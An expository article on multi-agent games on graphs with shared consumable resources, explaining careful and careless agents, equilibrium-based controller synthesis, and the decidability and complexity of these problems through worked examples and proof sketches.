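# Resource-bounded multi-agent games: how consumable and producible resources affect the decidability of equilibrium problems

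## Games on graphs with a resource that agents use and replenish

A resource-bounded game on a graph models several agents who take turns acting and draw on a resource that can run out, such as energy, fuel or raw material. The agents move a single token around a finite graph. Each move uses some of the resource, produces some, or leaves the stock unchanged, and each agent has its own goal for where the token should go. Computer scientists study these games to design controllers automatically. An engineer specifies what a system should do, and an algorithm either finds a way to make the system do it or proves that none exists.

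Reactive synthesis, the oldest form of this task, requires a controller to succeed even if its environment behaves in the worst possible way. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of a hydroelectric dam that must never flood, whatever its opponents, the weather and the grid operator, do. Treating the weather as an enemy is prudent, but it is often too pessimistic to treat every other part of a system that way, because the other parts may be companies, customers or robots with their own goals and no wish to cause harm for its own sake. For them, a better question is whether all the agents could settle on a pattern of behavior that none of them has a reason to abandon, that achieves the controller's purpose, and that never empties the shared store.

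An algorithm can answer that question when the agents share one resource, but Condurache, Dima and colleagues (2022) proved in *Careful Autonomous Agents in Environments With Multiple Common Resources* that no algorithm can when they share two, even for two agents with very simple goals.

### Arenas, plays and strategies

An arena is a finite directed graph with a starting state. Each state belongs to exactly one agent and has at least one outgoing edge. A token begins at the starting state, and the agent who owns the token's current state chooses which edge it follows next. The infinite path the token traces is called a play. Infinite plays are an idealization, but they spare the modeler an arbitrary cut-off and suit requirements like "every request gets an answer", which have no natural deadline. A state whose only edge loops back to itself represents the end of a game.

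A history is a finite prefix of a play. A strategy for an agent maps each history ending in one of that agent's states to a next state along an edge of the arena. Strategies are deterministic and can use unlimited memory. Past moves determine how much of the resource is left, so an agent can act differently when the store is full than when it is low. Unlimited memory also makes a strategy an infinite object, and there are in general uncountably many strategies, so an algorithm cannot try them all.

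A strategy profile is one strategy for each agent. Since nothing is left to chance, a profile determines exactly one play.

### Four kinds of goal

An agent's goal is the set of plays that count as success for it. The agent's payoff is 1 if the play is in this set and 0 otherwise.

A reachability goal requires the token to visit some target state at least once, as when a robot has to get to its charging dock. A Büchi goal requires the token to visit a target infinitely often, as when the robot has to keep returning to its depot forever.

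A parity goal assigns a whole number to each state, and a play meets the goal if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The numbers rank an agent's duties. Brice's example is a delivery robot that serves an apartment block and a castle whose owner pays for priority. A delivery to the castle gets the number 0, the arrival of a castle parcel 1, a delivery to the apartments 2, the arrival of an apartment parcel 3, and everything else 4. If castle parcels keep arriving forever, the robot succeeds only if it keeps delivering to the castle. If they stop, its success depends on how it serves the apartments.

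Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for writing goals as formulas. It combines statements about the current state using "not", "or", "next" and "until", which can also be used to define "eventually" and "always". A typical formula is "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant".

Parity goals are the most general of these kinds of goal. A reachability goal becomes a Büchi goal if the token can never leave the target state, and a Büchi goal is a parity goal that uses only the numbers 0 and 1. Every LTL formula also translates into a parity goal, but on an arena that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula (Condurache, Dima and colleagues, 2019, *Energy sensitive rational synthesis*). LTL is therefore a compact notation for parity goals, but using it takes more computing time.

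### The resource

Each edge of the arena carries an integer. The literature calls it a cost, a little confusingly, because −2 means that the move uses two units and +1 means that it produces one. The resource level is the running total of these integers along a play, starting from zero. A play s₀s₁s₂… satisfies the energy condition if

cost(s₀,s₁) + cost(s₁,s₂) + … + cost(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ≥ 0 for every k ≥ 1.

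A play fails if its resource level ever drops below zero, even if the level later recovers. The basic model also sets no upper limit on the level, so even a small arena has infinitely many combinations of state and level.

With several resources, each edge has a list of integers, one for each resource. An edge marked (−2, +1) might use two units of fuel and produce one unit of goods. The energy condition applies to each resource separately.

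The resource called "energy" need not be literal energy. In Brice's example, a plant fills a hydrogen tank from which a robot refuels. The plant need not produce as much as possible, but the tank must always hold as much as the robot comes to take. *Rational Synthesis in the Commons with Careless and Careful Agents* (Condurache, Dima and colleagues, 2021) considers common-pool resources such as water, pastures and fish stocks. Anyone can use these, but what one agent takes, others cannot have. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that manage such commons without ruining them, and the paper presents its algorithms as a contribution to engineering similar arrangements.

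### Equilibria, careful agents and careless ones

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Write σ for the profile, and σ[i→τ] for the same profile with agent i's strategy replaced by τ. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative τ,

payoffᵢ(σ) ≥ payoffᵢ(σ[i→τ]).

Because payoffs are only 0 or 1, an agent who already succeeds cannot do better. A strategy profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no failing agent could succeed by changing only its own strategy.

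One agent, the controller, has a goal that expresses what the whole system should do. The engineer designs the controller's strategy, and the controller will not deviate from it, so the relevant notion is the fixed Nash equilibrium. This is defined like a Nash equilibrium, except that it ignores the controller's deviations.

Whether an agent gains from a deviation depends on its attitude to the resource. A careless agent considers only its goal and will drain the store if that lets it reach the goal. A careful agent counts a play as a success only if the play meets the goal and satisfies the energy condition, so it has no incentive to deviate in a way that empties the store. The controller is always careful.

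Every solution for careless agents is therefore also a solution for careful ones. If a profile's play keeps the level at zero or above, any deviation that would tempt a careful agent would also tempt a careless agent with the same goal. But some solutions for careful agents are not solutions for careless ones, as the worked game below shows.

Cooperative rational synthesis is the problem of finding a fixed Nash equilibrium whose play meets the controller's goal and the energy condition. Non-cooperative rational synthesis is the problem of finding a strategy for the controller such that the play of *every* fixed Nash equilibrium containing it meets both. Condurache, Dima and colleagues (2023) describe the practical difference in *Synthesis of Resource-Aware Controllers Against Rational Agents*. In the cooperative case, somebody must convince each agent that all the others are playing their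 part of the equilibrium. In the non-cooperative case, nobody suggests anything to the other agents, so the controller's strategy has to work in whichever equilibrium they reach.

Some papers on the cooperative problem use ordinary Nash equilibria instead of fixed ones. This makes no difference when the system and the controller have the same goal, because the controller then succeeds in every solution and has no profitable deviation to ignore.

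Nash's original theorem needs agents who randomize, but turn-based games on graphs always have an equilibrium without randomization, a contrast drawn in *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026). The difficulty is finding an equilibrium that serves the controller. Deciding whether every equilibrium does so can be much harder than deciding whether some equilibrium does. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) treats agents who rank plays using finite automata, with no resource. In that setting the cooperative problem is decidable, but the non-cooperative one is undecidable even for two agents.

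### A worked game with one resource

The 2021 paper by Condurache and colleagues contains a small three-agent game that illustrates most of these definitions. Agent 1, the controller, owns state a, agent 2 owns b, and agent 3 owns c. There are also three end states, where the token loops forever without using any of the resource. E2 satisfies only agent 2, E3 satisfies only agent 3, and E12 satisfies agents 1 and 2.

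| Edge | Owner | Change in level |
|---|---|---|
| a → a | agent 1 | +1 |
| a → b | agent 1 | −1 |
| b → b | agent 2 | +1 |
| b → E2 | agent 2 | −1 |
| b → c | agent 2 | −1 |
| c → E3 | agent 3 | −2 |
| c → E12 | agent 3 | −1 |

The second loop must be at b. If it were at c, the example would fail, because agent 3 could charge there and then leave for E3 at any time.

The controller wants to reach E12 but can get there only through c, where agent 3 chooses the next move. Agent 3 gains nothing from E12 and much prefers E3. Suppose all agents are careful, agent 2 moves straight from b to c, and agent 3 plans to go to E12. The outcome then depends on how many times the controller takes the loop at a before leaving.

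| Loops at a | Level at b | Level at c | Level at E12 | Level at E3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | the controller's goal is out of reach |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | an equilibrium that satisfies the controller |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | agent 3 gains by going to E3 |

With three loops, the token arrives at c with one unit left. The edge to E12 uses one unit and the edge to E3 uses two. Agent 3 cannot reach its goal without driving the level below zero, and because it is careful, it does not count that as a success. Agents 1 and 2 both succeed, and no agent can gain by changing its strategy, so the profile solves the cooperative problem.

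With four loops, agent 3 has two units at c, exactly the amount E3 requires. It deviates, so the strategies are no longer in equilibrium and the controller fails. No later move can repair this, because no edge lets any agent discard the surplus unit.

With two loops at a and none at b, the token reaches c at level 0, and either exit violates the energy condition. Agent 2 can still prevent this by looping once at b, because the level at c must be exactly 1, which takes exactly three loops at a and b in total.

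A surplus never hurts a single agent planning a route under the energy condition, because any route that works from a level of 5 also works from a level of 6. But a surplus can destroy an equilibrium if, like agent 3, an agent keeps to the plan only because it has too little of the resource to deviate. The agents may therefore have to reach an exact level, while a single agent only has to reach a minimum.

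If agents 2 and 3 are careless, no number of loops helps, because any play that satisfies the controller goes from c to E12, and agent 3 would deviate to E3 whatever the resource level. The game therefore has a careful solution but no careless one.

It has no non-cooperative solution either, even with careful agents. Whatever number of loops the controller picks, agent 2 can make sure the store holds enough and then go to E2. Agent 2 is satisfied there, and agent 3 never gets a move. This is also an equilibrium, and the controller fails in it. If the controller instead loops at a forever, it never reaches its goal.

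### What an algorithm can decide

A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions of the same form. Here each question consists of an arena with its costs and goals, and the answer is yes if the game has a solution. The problem is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the correct answer on every input, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. Even when the general problem is undecidable, many individual games with two resources can be solved quickly by hand.

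Some undecidable problems still have an algorithm that works for one of the two answers. A problem is recursively enumerable if some algorithm halts and answers yes whenever the true answer is yes, but may run forever when the true answer is no. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. One can run the program and answer yes if it stops, but a program that has not stopped after a year may still stop later. A problem is co-recursively enumerable if the same holds with yes and no exchanged. A problem with both properties is decidable, since one can run the two algorithms side by side until one of them halts.

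Proofs of undecidability nearly always use a reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If B were decidable, A would be too, because one could translate any instance of A and solve the result. So if A is known to be undecidable, B must be undecidable as well. To show that an equilibrium problem is undecidable, one gives an algorithm that turns each program into a game that has the required kind of equilibrium exactly when the program halts.

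### Two-counter machines

These programs are usually very simple. A two-counter machine is a finite program with two counters, x and y, that hold non-negative integers and start at zero. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter and moves to a specified line, or tests whether a counter is zero. If it is zero, the program moves to one line. Otherwise, it subtracts 1 from the counter and moves to another. Here is a program of four lines.

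1. Add 1 to x and go to line 2.
2. Add 1 to x and go to line 3.
3. If x is zero, halt; otherwise subtract 1 from x and go to line 4.
4. Add 1 to y and go to line 3.

The first two lines put 2 into x. Lines 3 and 4 move the units to y one at a time, and the program halts after seven instructions with x = 0 and y = 2. Changing one letter, so that line 4 adds to x instead of y, makes the program run forever, because line 4 puts back each unit that line 3 subtracts.

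Anyone can see whether a program this short halts, but Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that no algorithm can decide this for all two-counter programs. This is because two counters are enough to simulate any computer. One counter can hold several numbers, for instance a, b and c as 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ, while the other serves as scratch space. To add 1 to a, the program doubles the first counter by repeatedly subtracting 1 from it and adding 2 to the second, then moving the result back. To test whether a is zero, it checks whether the first counter is odd. A handful of simulated counters is enough to reproduce the memory of an ordinary machine.

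The halting problem for two-counter machines is recursively enumerable, because one can run the program and wait for it to halt. Brice states Minsky's theorem in its sharper form, that the problem is not co-recursively enumerable, meaning that no algorithm recognizes exactly the programs that run forever.

Halting is decidable for programs with only one counter, and for programs with many counters but no way to test for zero. It becomes undecidable when a program has at least two counters and can test them for zero. A zero test is a special case of a guard, which is a lower or upper bound that a counter must satisfy before the program may take a step. The three-agent game already contains something close to a guard, because the controller's equilibrium exists only if the level at c equals 1.

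### How hard a decidable problem is

Complexity classes sort decidable problems by the time or memory they need as the input length n grows.

PTIME contains the problems that some algorithm solves within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. NP contains those whose yes answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. 2EXPTIME contains those solvable in doubly exponential time, meaning within 2 to the power 2ᵖ steps, where p is a polynomial in n. With p = 5 the bound is about four billion, and with p = 10 it has 309 digits.

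Each of these classes contains the ones before it. 2EXPTIME is known to be strictly larger than PSPACE, but whether NP is strictly larger than PTIME is an open question. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class. The baseline for LTL goals is plain reactive synthesis, which has one controller, one opponent and no resource, and is already 2EXPTIME-complete. If an equilibrium problem with LTL goals is also in 2EXPTIME, then adding agents and a resource does not move it to a higher complexity class.

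All these bounds are measured against the length of the input, which depends on how the costs are written. A cost of one million takes 20 digits in binary and a million tally marks in unary. Suppose that in the worked game the edge from c to E12 costs 1,000,000 and the edge from c to E3 costs 1,000,001. The agents now have to arrive at c with exactly one million units, which takes 1,000,002 loops. In binary, the description of the game grows by only a few dozen digits, but the play that solves it has more than a million steps, so writing out that play is no longer a short proof of a yes answer. In unary, the description is itself millions of marks long, so the play is short by comparison. Likewise, an algorithm that works through the resource levels one by one is exponential in the length of the binary input but polynomial in the length of the unary input. For the problem with one resource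 and careful agents, Condurache and colleagues showed in 2021 that the cooperative version with parity goals is PSPACE-complete when costs are in binary and in NP when they are in unary.

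## How an equilibrium question becomes a question about one play

One can tell from a play alone whether some equilibrium produces it. An algorithm can therefore search for a suitable play, which is a path through a finite graph, instead of searching through the uncountably many strategy profiles. All the positive results on cooperative synthesis start from this observation.

### The punishing coalition

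Suppose that all agents other than i, including the controller, drop their own goals and work together to make i fail. They form the punishing coalition. Let Wᵢ be the set of states from which i has a strategy that meets its goal whatever the coalition does.

From a state outside Wᵢ, the coalition has a strategy that makes i fail whatever i does. The definition alone allows states where neither side can guarantee its outcome, but Donald Martin proved in 1975 that no such states exist for a very broad class of goals, including all the ones used here. For parity goals, the coalition's strategy can also be positional, meaning that each move depends only on the current state.

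Ummels (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, used these sets to characterize equilibrium plays. For fixed equilibria, the test is that **a play is the outcome of an equilibrium exactly when every agent i other than the controller either meets its goal or never passes through a state in Wᵢ.**

One direction has a short proof. Suppose a profile produces a play on which agent i fails, and the play passes through a state s in Wᵢ. Agent i can follow the profile as far as s and then switch to its winning strategy. That strategy wins against anything the others do, including following the profile, so agent i gains by deviating and the profile is not an equilibrium.

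Conversely, we can build a profile around any play that passes the test. Every agent follows the play as long as everyone else does. If the token leaves the play, the agent who owns the last state on the play must have deviated, because only one agent chooses at each state. The others then switch permanently to the coalition's strategy against that agent.

Suppose a failing agent j leaves the play at a state s. The test guarantees that s is outside Wⱼ. The state j moves to is also outside Wⱼ, because otherwise j could win from s by making that move. The coalition can therefore make j fail from there, so j gains nothing by deviating. Agents who already succeed have nothing to gain, so the profile is an equilibrium.

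Game theorists call these threat or trigger strategies, and they also underlie the "folk theorems" about repeated games. Ummels showed that the resulting equilibrium needs only finite memory, proportional to the square of the number of states. The agents have to remember where they are on the play and, after a deviation, whom to punish. Ummels also showed that if a randomized equilibrium makes some agents succeed and others fail with certainty, some deterministic equilibrium does too.

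The punishers need not want to carry out their threats when the time comes, because a Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent gains by deviating alone. Subgame-perfect equilibria rule out such empty threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history. Brice, whose thesis is mainly about these equilibria, proved that finding one with prescribed successes and failures is also NP-complete for parity goals.

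### Where the past matters

Both halves of the argument assume that an agent's prospects depend only on the current state, not on how the token got there. This assumption is safe if goals are prefix-independent, meaning that adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a play meets the goal. Parity and Büchi goals have this property because they depend only on what happens infinitely often.

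Reachability goals lack this property, but the test still works for them. An agent that fails a reachability goal never visits its target during the play, so nothing that has already happened in the play can help it meet the goal.

Safety goals, which require the token never to enter certain unsafe states, need a different test. Suppose the token enters an unsafe state at step 5 and then reaches a region where the agent could stay safe forever. The agent would win a new game starting there, but in this one it has already failed and has no reason to deviate. Condurache, Filiot and colleagues (2016), in *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis*, therefore require only that, if agent i fails, the token does not pass through Wᵢ before the first unsafe state.

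The energy condition also depends on the past, since every move so far affects the current energy level. This is why it matters so much whether agents are careless or careful.

### The test as a formula

The test translates directly into linear temporal logic. Write φᵢ for the formula that expresses agent i's goal, with agent 1 as the controller, and use Wᵢ as shorthand for "the token is now in one of the states of Wᵢ". The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". A play solves the cooperative problem without resources exactly when it satisfies

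φ₁ ∧ (¬φ₂ → □¬W₂) ∧ … ∧ (¬φₙ → □¬Wₙ).

The first part is the controller's goal. Each of the others is a conditional about one agent: if agent i fails, the token is never in Wᵢ. If agent i succeeds, the conditional is automatically true, so the play may pass through Wᵢ, that agent's winning states.

A parity goal takes one clause for each state s with an odd number:

□◇s → (□◇t₁ ∨ □◇t₂ ∨ …),

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the states with smaller even numbers. Since □◇ means "infinitely often", the clause requires that if s keeps recurring, then some state with a smaller even number does too. The whole formula is only polynomially longer than the description of the game.

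If a play satisfies the formula, some equilibrium produces it, but other profiles may produce the same play without being equilibria, for instance because nobody punishes deviators. The 2021 paper by Condurache and colleagues states the equivalence for every profile that produces the play. This is too strong, but the paper's results need the equivalence only for some profile.

The formula shows why the three-agent game from the previous section has no careless solution. Agent 3 can move from c to E3, so W₃ consists of c and E3. Every play that satisfies the controller passes through c and then ends at E12, where agent 3 fails.

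If the second exit from c leads to a new state d instead of E3, and agent 2 chooses between E3 and E2 at d, then agent 3 can no longer force the play to E3. So c is no longer in W₃, and the play through c to E12 passes the test. Agent 2's threat to answer a deviation by going to E2 deters agent 3. Four or even fifty loops at a now work as well as three, because a surplus gives a careless agent no new options.

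The threat would work even if carrying it out hurt agent 2. Suppose agent 2 could choose at d between an end state that satisfies agents 2 and 3 and one that satisfies nobody. Agent 2 could still threaten to choose the second, and the play to E12 would still be a Nash equilibrium outcome.

### Results without a resource

An algorithm for the problem without resources must compute the sets Wᵢ and find a play that satisfies the formula. How hard it is to find such a play depends on the goals.

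Ummels gave a polynomial-time algorithm for Büchi goals. It works because visiting more states never makes a Büchi goal fail. The algorithm divides the arena into strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of states in which the token can travel from any state to any other. A play eventually stays inside one of them. For each component, the algorithm does the following.

1. It discards the component if it contains no target state of the controller.
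2. It lists the agents who have no target state in the component. They fail on every play that stays there.
3. It deletes every state in the winning set of a listed agent.
4. If nothing was there to delete, the component is good, and the token can tour all of it forever. Otherwise, the algorithm divides what is left into components and starts again.

The token must also be able to reach a good component without passing through the winning sets of the agents on its list. Each new round uses at least one fewer state than the last, so there are at most as many rounds as states.

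For parity goals this fails, because a visit to a state with a small odd number can turn success into failure, so choosing which agents should succeed becomes a combinatorial problem. Ummels proved that the problem is NP-complete by translating the satisfiability problem for logical formulas into it. In the translation, the token cycles through the clauses of a formula forever. At each clause, the controller picks a literal from that clause, which is a variable X or its negation ¬X, and the token moves to a state that belongs to the agent for that variable. The agent for X fails if the controller picks X infinitely often. Whenever the controller picks ¬X, that agent can escape to a dead end, where it succeeds and the controller fails.

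In an equilibrium that satisfies the controller, the agent for X therefore cannot both see X picked forever and get a chance to escape. The controller's picks must be consistent in the long run, so they define a truth assignment that satisfies every clause. Conversely, the controller can use any satisfying assignment to choose which literals to pick.

This translation uses one agent for each variable. If the number of agents is fixed, an algorithm can try every set of failing agents, and the problem usually gets easier. The following table combines the results of Ummels with those of Condurache and colleagues (2016).

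| Goals | Any number of agents | Fixed number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | PTIME-complete | PTIME-complete |
| Reachability or safety | NP-complete | PTIME-complete |
| Parity | NP-complete | in both NP and coNP |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The class coNP contains the problems whose *no* answers have short proofs. A problem in both NP and coNP is unlikely to be NP-complete.

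Reachability is harder than Büchi, even though a reachability goal becomes a Büchi goal when the token can never leave the target. With many agents, the token may have to leave one agent's target to visit another's, so the arena would need a separate copy of each state for every combination of targets already visited. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Careless agents and one shared resource

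Adding a resource that only the controller cares about does not change the sets Wᵢ, because whether a careless agent can win from a state does not depend on the resource level. The punishers can also ignore the level, and may even drain the resource to punish a deviator, because the energy condition applies only to the play that the agents actually follow. Condurache and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a careless solution exists exactly when some play satisfies the formula above and never takes the level below zero.

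Once an algorithm has chosen which agents may fail, it can delete their winning sets from the arena. It must then find a play in the remaining graph that meets the goals of the controller and all the other agents while keeping the level at zero or above. No agent opposes this search, so it is like a single planner choosing a route.

Suppose such a play exists. From some point on, the token visits only states that it visits infinitely often. If the level never exceeds some bound, there are finitely many combinations of state and level, so one of them occurs infinitely often after that point. Between two of these occurrences that are far enough apart, the token completes a cycle that meets all the goals and returns the level to its starting value.

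If the level has no bound, the token must eventually return to a state with more of the resource than it had there before. The play between the two visits contains a charging cycle, a cycle whose costs add up to a positive number. With a charging cycle, it hardly matters how much the rest of the play consumes. The token repeats the cycle until it has stored enough for a tour that meets the goals, makes the tour, then returns to charge again. Chatterjee and Doyen (2010), in *Energy Parity Games*, proved a version of this result for one agent with one parity goal by cutting the play into simple cycles.

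### A short proof that a solution exists

To be in NP, the problem needs a short proof, or certificate, for every *yes* answer. The play can be far too long to serve as one when resource amounts are written in binary. In one of Chatterjee and Doyen's examples, the token has to travel back and forth between a target state and a charging loop at opposite ends of a line. If the line has 11 states, each step uses 1,000 units and each turn of the loop produces one unit, then every round trip uses 20,000 units and so requires 20,000 turns of the loop.

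The certificate of Condurache and colleagues lists each cycle only once. It consists of:

- the agents who are allowed to fail and, for each of them, a positional strategy for the punishing coalition;
- a goal cycle, which is a closed tour that meets the goals of the controller and of every agent who is not on the list;
- a charging cycle, in case the goal cycle uses more than it produces;
- two paths that link these cycles, one in each direction;
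- a path from the starting state to the goal cycle, possibly with another charging cycle on the way to build up a reserve.

All these paths and cycles must stay outside the winning sets of the agents on the list, and the positional strategies prove that they do. Once the coalition's moves are fixed, only the failing agent has choices left, and an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether that agent can still succeed.

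The remaining checks are arithmetic. The charging cycle must have a positive total, and the resource level must stay at zero or above until the play reaches the first cycle that raises it. After that, repeating the charging cycle enough times covers all other consumption, and the procedure doesn't need to write out the number of repetitions.

The published list of checks omits the resource level on the path to the charging cycle. If the goal cycle uses up some of the resource and the token has not built up a reserve beforehand, the level after the first tour must still cover that path. Without this check, the certificate could pass even though the play runs out of the resource there. The path is short, so the extra check takes little time and the problem remains in NP.

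### Büchi goals in polynomial time

For Büchi goals, Condurache and colleagues sketch a polynomial-time procedure. It finds a play within the controller's resource limits inside a component and checks whether any agent whose goal fails could have won along the way. If so, it deletes the states where this was possible and tries again. As written, the procedure can delete too many states, because the play it finds may fail an agent that a small detour would have satisfied. Searching for a play that satisfies every agent with a target in the component, as Ummels's algorithm does, fixes this.

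Sometimes the agents don't have enough of the resource for such a play, although a play in a smaller part of the component would still work. The procedure therefore removes some edges as well as states. First it deletes the edges that need more of the resource than the agents can ever build up. If the rest of the component contains a charging cycle, the token can keep visiting all of it forever. If not, only cycles with a total of exactly zero can be repeated forever, since any loss would be permanent. The procedure keeps the edges on those cycles, deletes the others and divides the result into components again. Every round removes something, so the number of rounds is polynomial.

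Plays that never run out of energy can also be found quickly. Dziadek, Fahrenberg and Schlehuber-Caissier (2022), in *ω-Regular Energy Problems*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one meeting several Büchi goals at once. It adapts the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to find the highest energy level the token can have at each state. Their model limits how much energy can be stored, but the running time does not depend on the limit, so one can set it high enough to have no effect. They tested the algorithm on a model of a satellite that charges in sunlight and has to repeat several tasks forever. With 11 tasks the model had 14,582 states, and the program took about 20 minutes.

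### Why the complexity does not rise

Without a resource, the cooperative problem is PTIME-complete for Büchi goals and NP-complete for parity goals. With careless agents and one resource, it has the same complexity, even when costs are written in binary. It cannot be easier, because a game without a resource is the special case in which every cost is zero.

The problem is no harder because the energy level only has to stay above a minimum, and the formula sets no maximum. A certificate can therefore show that a cycle gains energy without specifying how many times the token goes round it. This depends on the particular form of the formula, since deciding whether a play can satisfy both an arbitrary LTL formula and the energy condition is PSPACE-complete.

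Having several resources would also leave the sets Wᵢ unchanged, so only the search for a play within the resource limits would become harder. Careful agents do change the sets, because whether a careful agent can win from a state depends on how much of the resource is left when the token arrives there.

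## One shared resource that every agent protects

Whether a careful agent can win from a state depends on the resource level there, and a higher level never hurts an agent who has deviated. Each agent therefore has a single threshold at each state. The 2021 paper by Condurache and colleagues computes these thresholds to solve the careful problem.

### Credit

The credit of agent i at state s is the smallest resource level from which i can meet its goal and keep the level at zero or above, whatever the punishing coalition does. If no level is enough, the credit is infinite.

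The coalition can make a careful agent fail by keeping it away from its goal or by emptying the store. Even careful punishers can threaten to empty the store.

In the three-agent game, agent 3 has credit 2 at c, credit 0 at E3, and infinite credit everywhere else. At b, for example, its credit is infinite because agent 2 could loop there forever. Agent 2 has credit 0 at b because it can loop once to gain a unit and then spend that unit on the move to E2.

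The coalition's options can raise an agent's credit. Suppose agent 3's exit from c leads, without using any units, to a new state d, where agent 2 chooses between two paths to E3, one that uses two units and one that uses five. To punish agent 3, agent 2 would take the five-unit path, so agent 3's credit at c rises from 2 to 5. Agent 3 now keeps to the plan at any level from 1 to 4, and the controller can loop at a between three and six times instead of exactly three.

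### How to compute the credit

To find agent i's credits, an algorithm has to solve a game between i and the coalition, where i must meet a parity goal and keep the level at zero or above. These are the energy parity games of Chatterjee and Doyen. They proved that a finite credit is at most (n − 1)·W, where n is the number of states and W is the largest amount that any edge uses or produces. In their example of a line with 11 states and 1,000 units per step, an agent who starts at the target needs 10,000 units to reach the charging loop, which equals this bound. They also showed that the problem of deciding whether an agent's credit at a state is finite is in both NP and coNP.

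The algorithm first looks for a positional strategy under which every cycle that the token completes either raises the resource level, or leaves it unchanged and its smallest parity number is even. Every agent who can win has such a strategy.

To find it, the algorithm adjusts the cost of each edge. If the edge leaves a state with parity number k, the algorithm adds 1/(n+1)ᵏ⁺¹ when k is even and subtracts it when k is odd. With three states, the changes are +1/4 for the number 0, −1/16 for 1 and +1/64 for 2. A break-even cycle through states numbered 1 and 2 then totals −3/64 and counts as a loss, while one through states numbered 0 and 1 totals +3/16 and counts as a gain. The changes cannot cancel a real loss of one unit, because they add at most 3/4 to a cycle through three states.

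The remaining game is only about the resource level, and an algorithm can solve it by repeatedly estimating the credit needed at each state. Every estimate starts at 0. An edge with cost c to a state t requires the estimate at t, minus c, or zero if that is negative. The new estimate is the smallest requirement among the outgoing edges at agent i's states and the largest at the coalition's states. The estimates never fall, and they eventually settle except at states where they pass the largest possible finite credit. The credit at those states is infinite.

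A strategy that keeps gaining resource may still fail the parity goal. The agent therefore builds up a large enough reserve, uses some of it to force a visit to a state with a small even number, and goes back to saving. A recursive procedure removes the states from which the agent cannot repeat this cycle forever.

The full algorithm's running time is proportional to W, so it is exponential in the input length when costs are in binary. Computing the credits takes little memory, though. Chatterjee and Doyen proved that the coalition can do as well with a positional strategy as with any other, so the credit is the largest amount that agent i needs against any positional strategy. An algorithm can try these strategies one after another, reusing the same memory. Condurache and colleagues don't discuss this step, but their polynomial-space result depends on it.

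### An upper bound from the equilibrium, a lower bound from the resource

When agents are careless, a failing agent i rules out every state in Wᵢ. When they are careful, it rules out each state s only at resource levels of at least agent i's credit at s.

Write x for the current level and Fᵢ for "the token is at some state s, and x is at least agent i's credit at s". A play solves the careful cooperative problem exactly when it satisfies

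φ₁ ∧ □(x ≥ 0) ∧ (¬φ₂ → □¬F₂) ∧ … ∧ (¬φₙ → □¬Fₙ).

The punishment argument still works with levels included. Suppose a failing agent j deviates from the play at a level below its credit. If the move takes the level below zero, j fails immediately. Otherwise, the new level must be below j's credit at the new state, since otherwise j could have won from the old state with this move. The coalition can therefore make j fail from there. Conversely, if the play contains a forbidden pair, j can deviate there and win, because the level has never been negative up to that point.

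In the formula, the energy condition sets a lower bound on the level at every step, and the equilibrium sets upper bounds. In the three-agent game, these bounds leave only level 1 at c, because agent 3's credit of 2 rules out anything higher.

An upper bound applies only at states where some failing agent has a finite credit. At other states the level may rise arbitrarily high, as long as the agents can use up the surplus before the token reaches a state with an upper bound. If several failing agents have finite credits at the same state, the smallest credit sets the bound.

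### Why polynomial space is enough

Ordinary LTL cannot express this formula, because it compares the resource level with numbers. Demri and Gascon (2009), in *The Effects of Bounding Syntactic Resources on Presburger LTL*, studied extensions of LTL that can make such comparisons. They showed that letting a formula compare either two counters at neighboring steps of a play or the values of a single counter two steps apart is enough to make these logics undecidable. But with one counter and comparisons that look at most one step ahead, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even with numbers in binary. The careful formula is simpler, since it only compares the current level with constants.

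The arena becomes a one-counter automaton, a finite graph whose edges add integers to a counter. Demri and Gascon's method combines this automaton and the formula into a larger automaton, whose counter changes by at most one at each step and can be tested for being zero, positive or negative. The larger automaton can be exponentially large, but they proved that searching it for a suitable infinite run takes memory only logarithmic in its size. The whole procedure therefore needs only polynomial memory, since the search can generate parts of the automaton as needed instead of storing all of it.

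The formula is also short. In an arena with 100 states and costs of up to a million, for example, every finite credit is at most 99 million, so it has at most eight digits. The careful cooperative problem with Büchi or parity goals is therefore in PSPACE.

### The problem behind the lower bound

To prove that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, Condurache and colleagues reduced the reachability problem for bounded one-counter automata to it. The counter x of such an automaton must stay between 0 and a fixed bound b. Each transition has a guard d₁ ≤ x ≤ d₂, which x must satisfy before the transition changes it. The reachability problem is to decide whether the automaton, starting with its counter at 0, can reach a given location with the counter back at 0.

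*Reachability in Two-Clock Timed Automata is PSPACE-complete* (Fearnley and Jurdziński, 2013) proves that this question is PSPACE-complete. The title refers to an equivalent problem, then of open complexity, about automata that measure time with two clocks.

A single bounded counter can hold several smaller counters. Take a counter with four binary digits, whose value x runs from 0 to 15. The top two digits can serve as one small counter and the bottom two as another. The top counter equals 2 exactly when 8 ≤ x ≤ 11, which one guard can test. The bottom counter equals 2 when x is 2, 6, 10 or 14, and no single guard can test for exactly these four values. But if the top counter is already known to be 1, the automaton only has to test whether x is 6. So the automaton can test a small counter whenever the values of all the counters above it are known.

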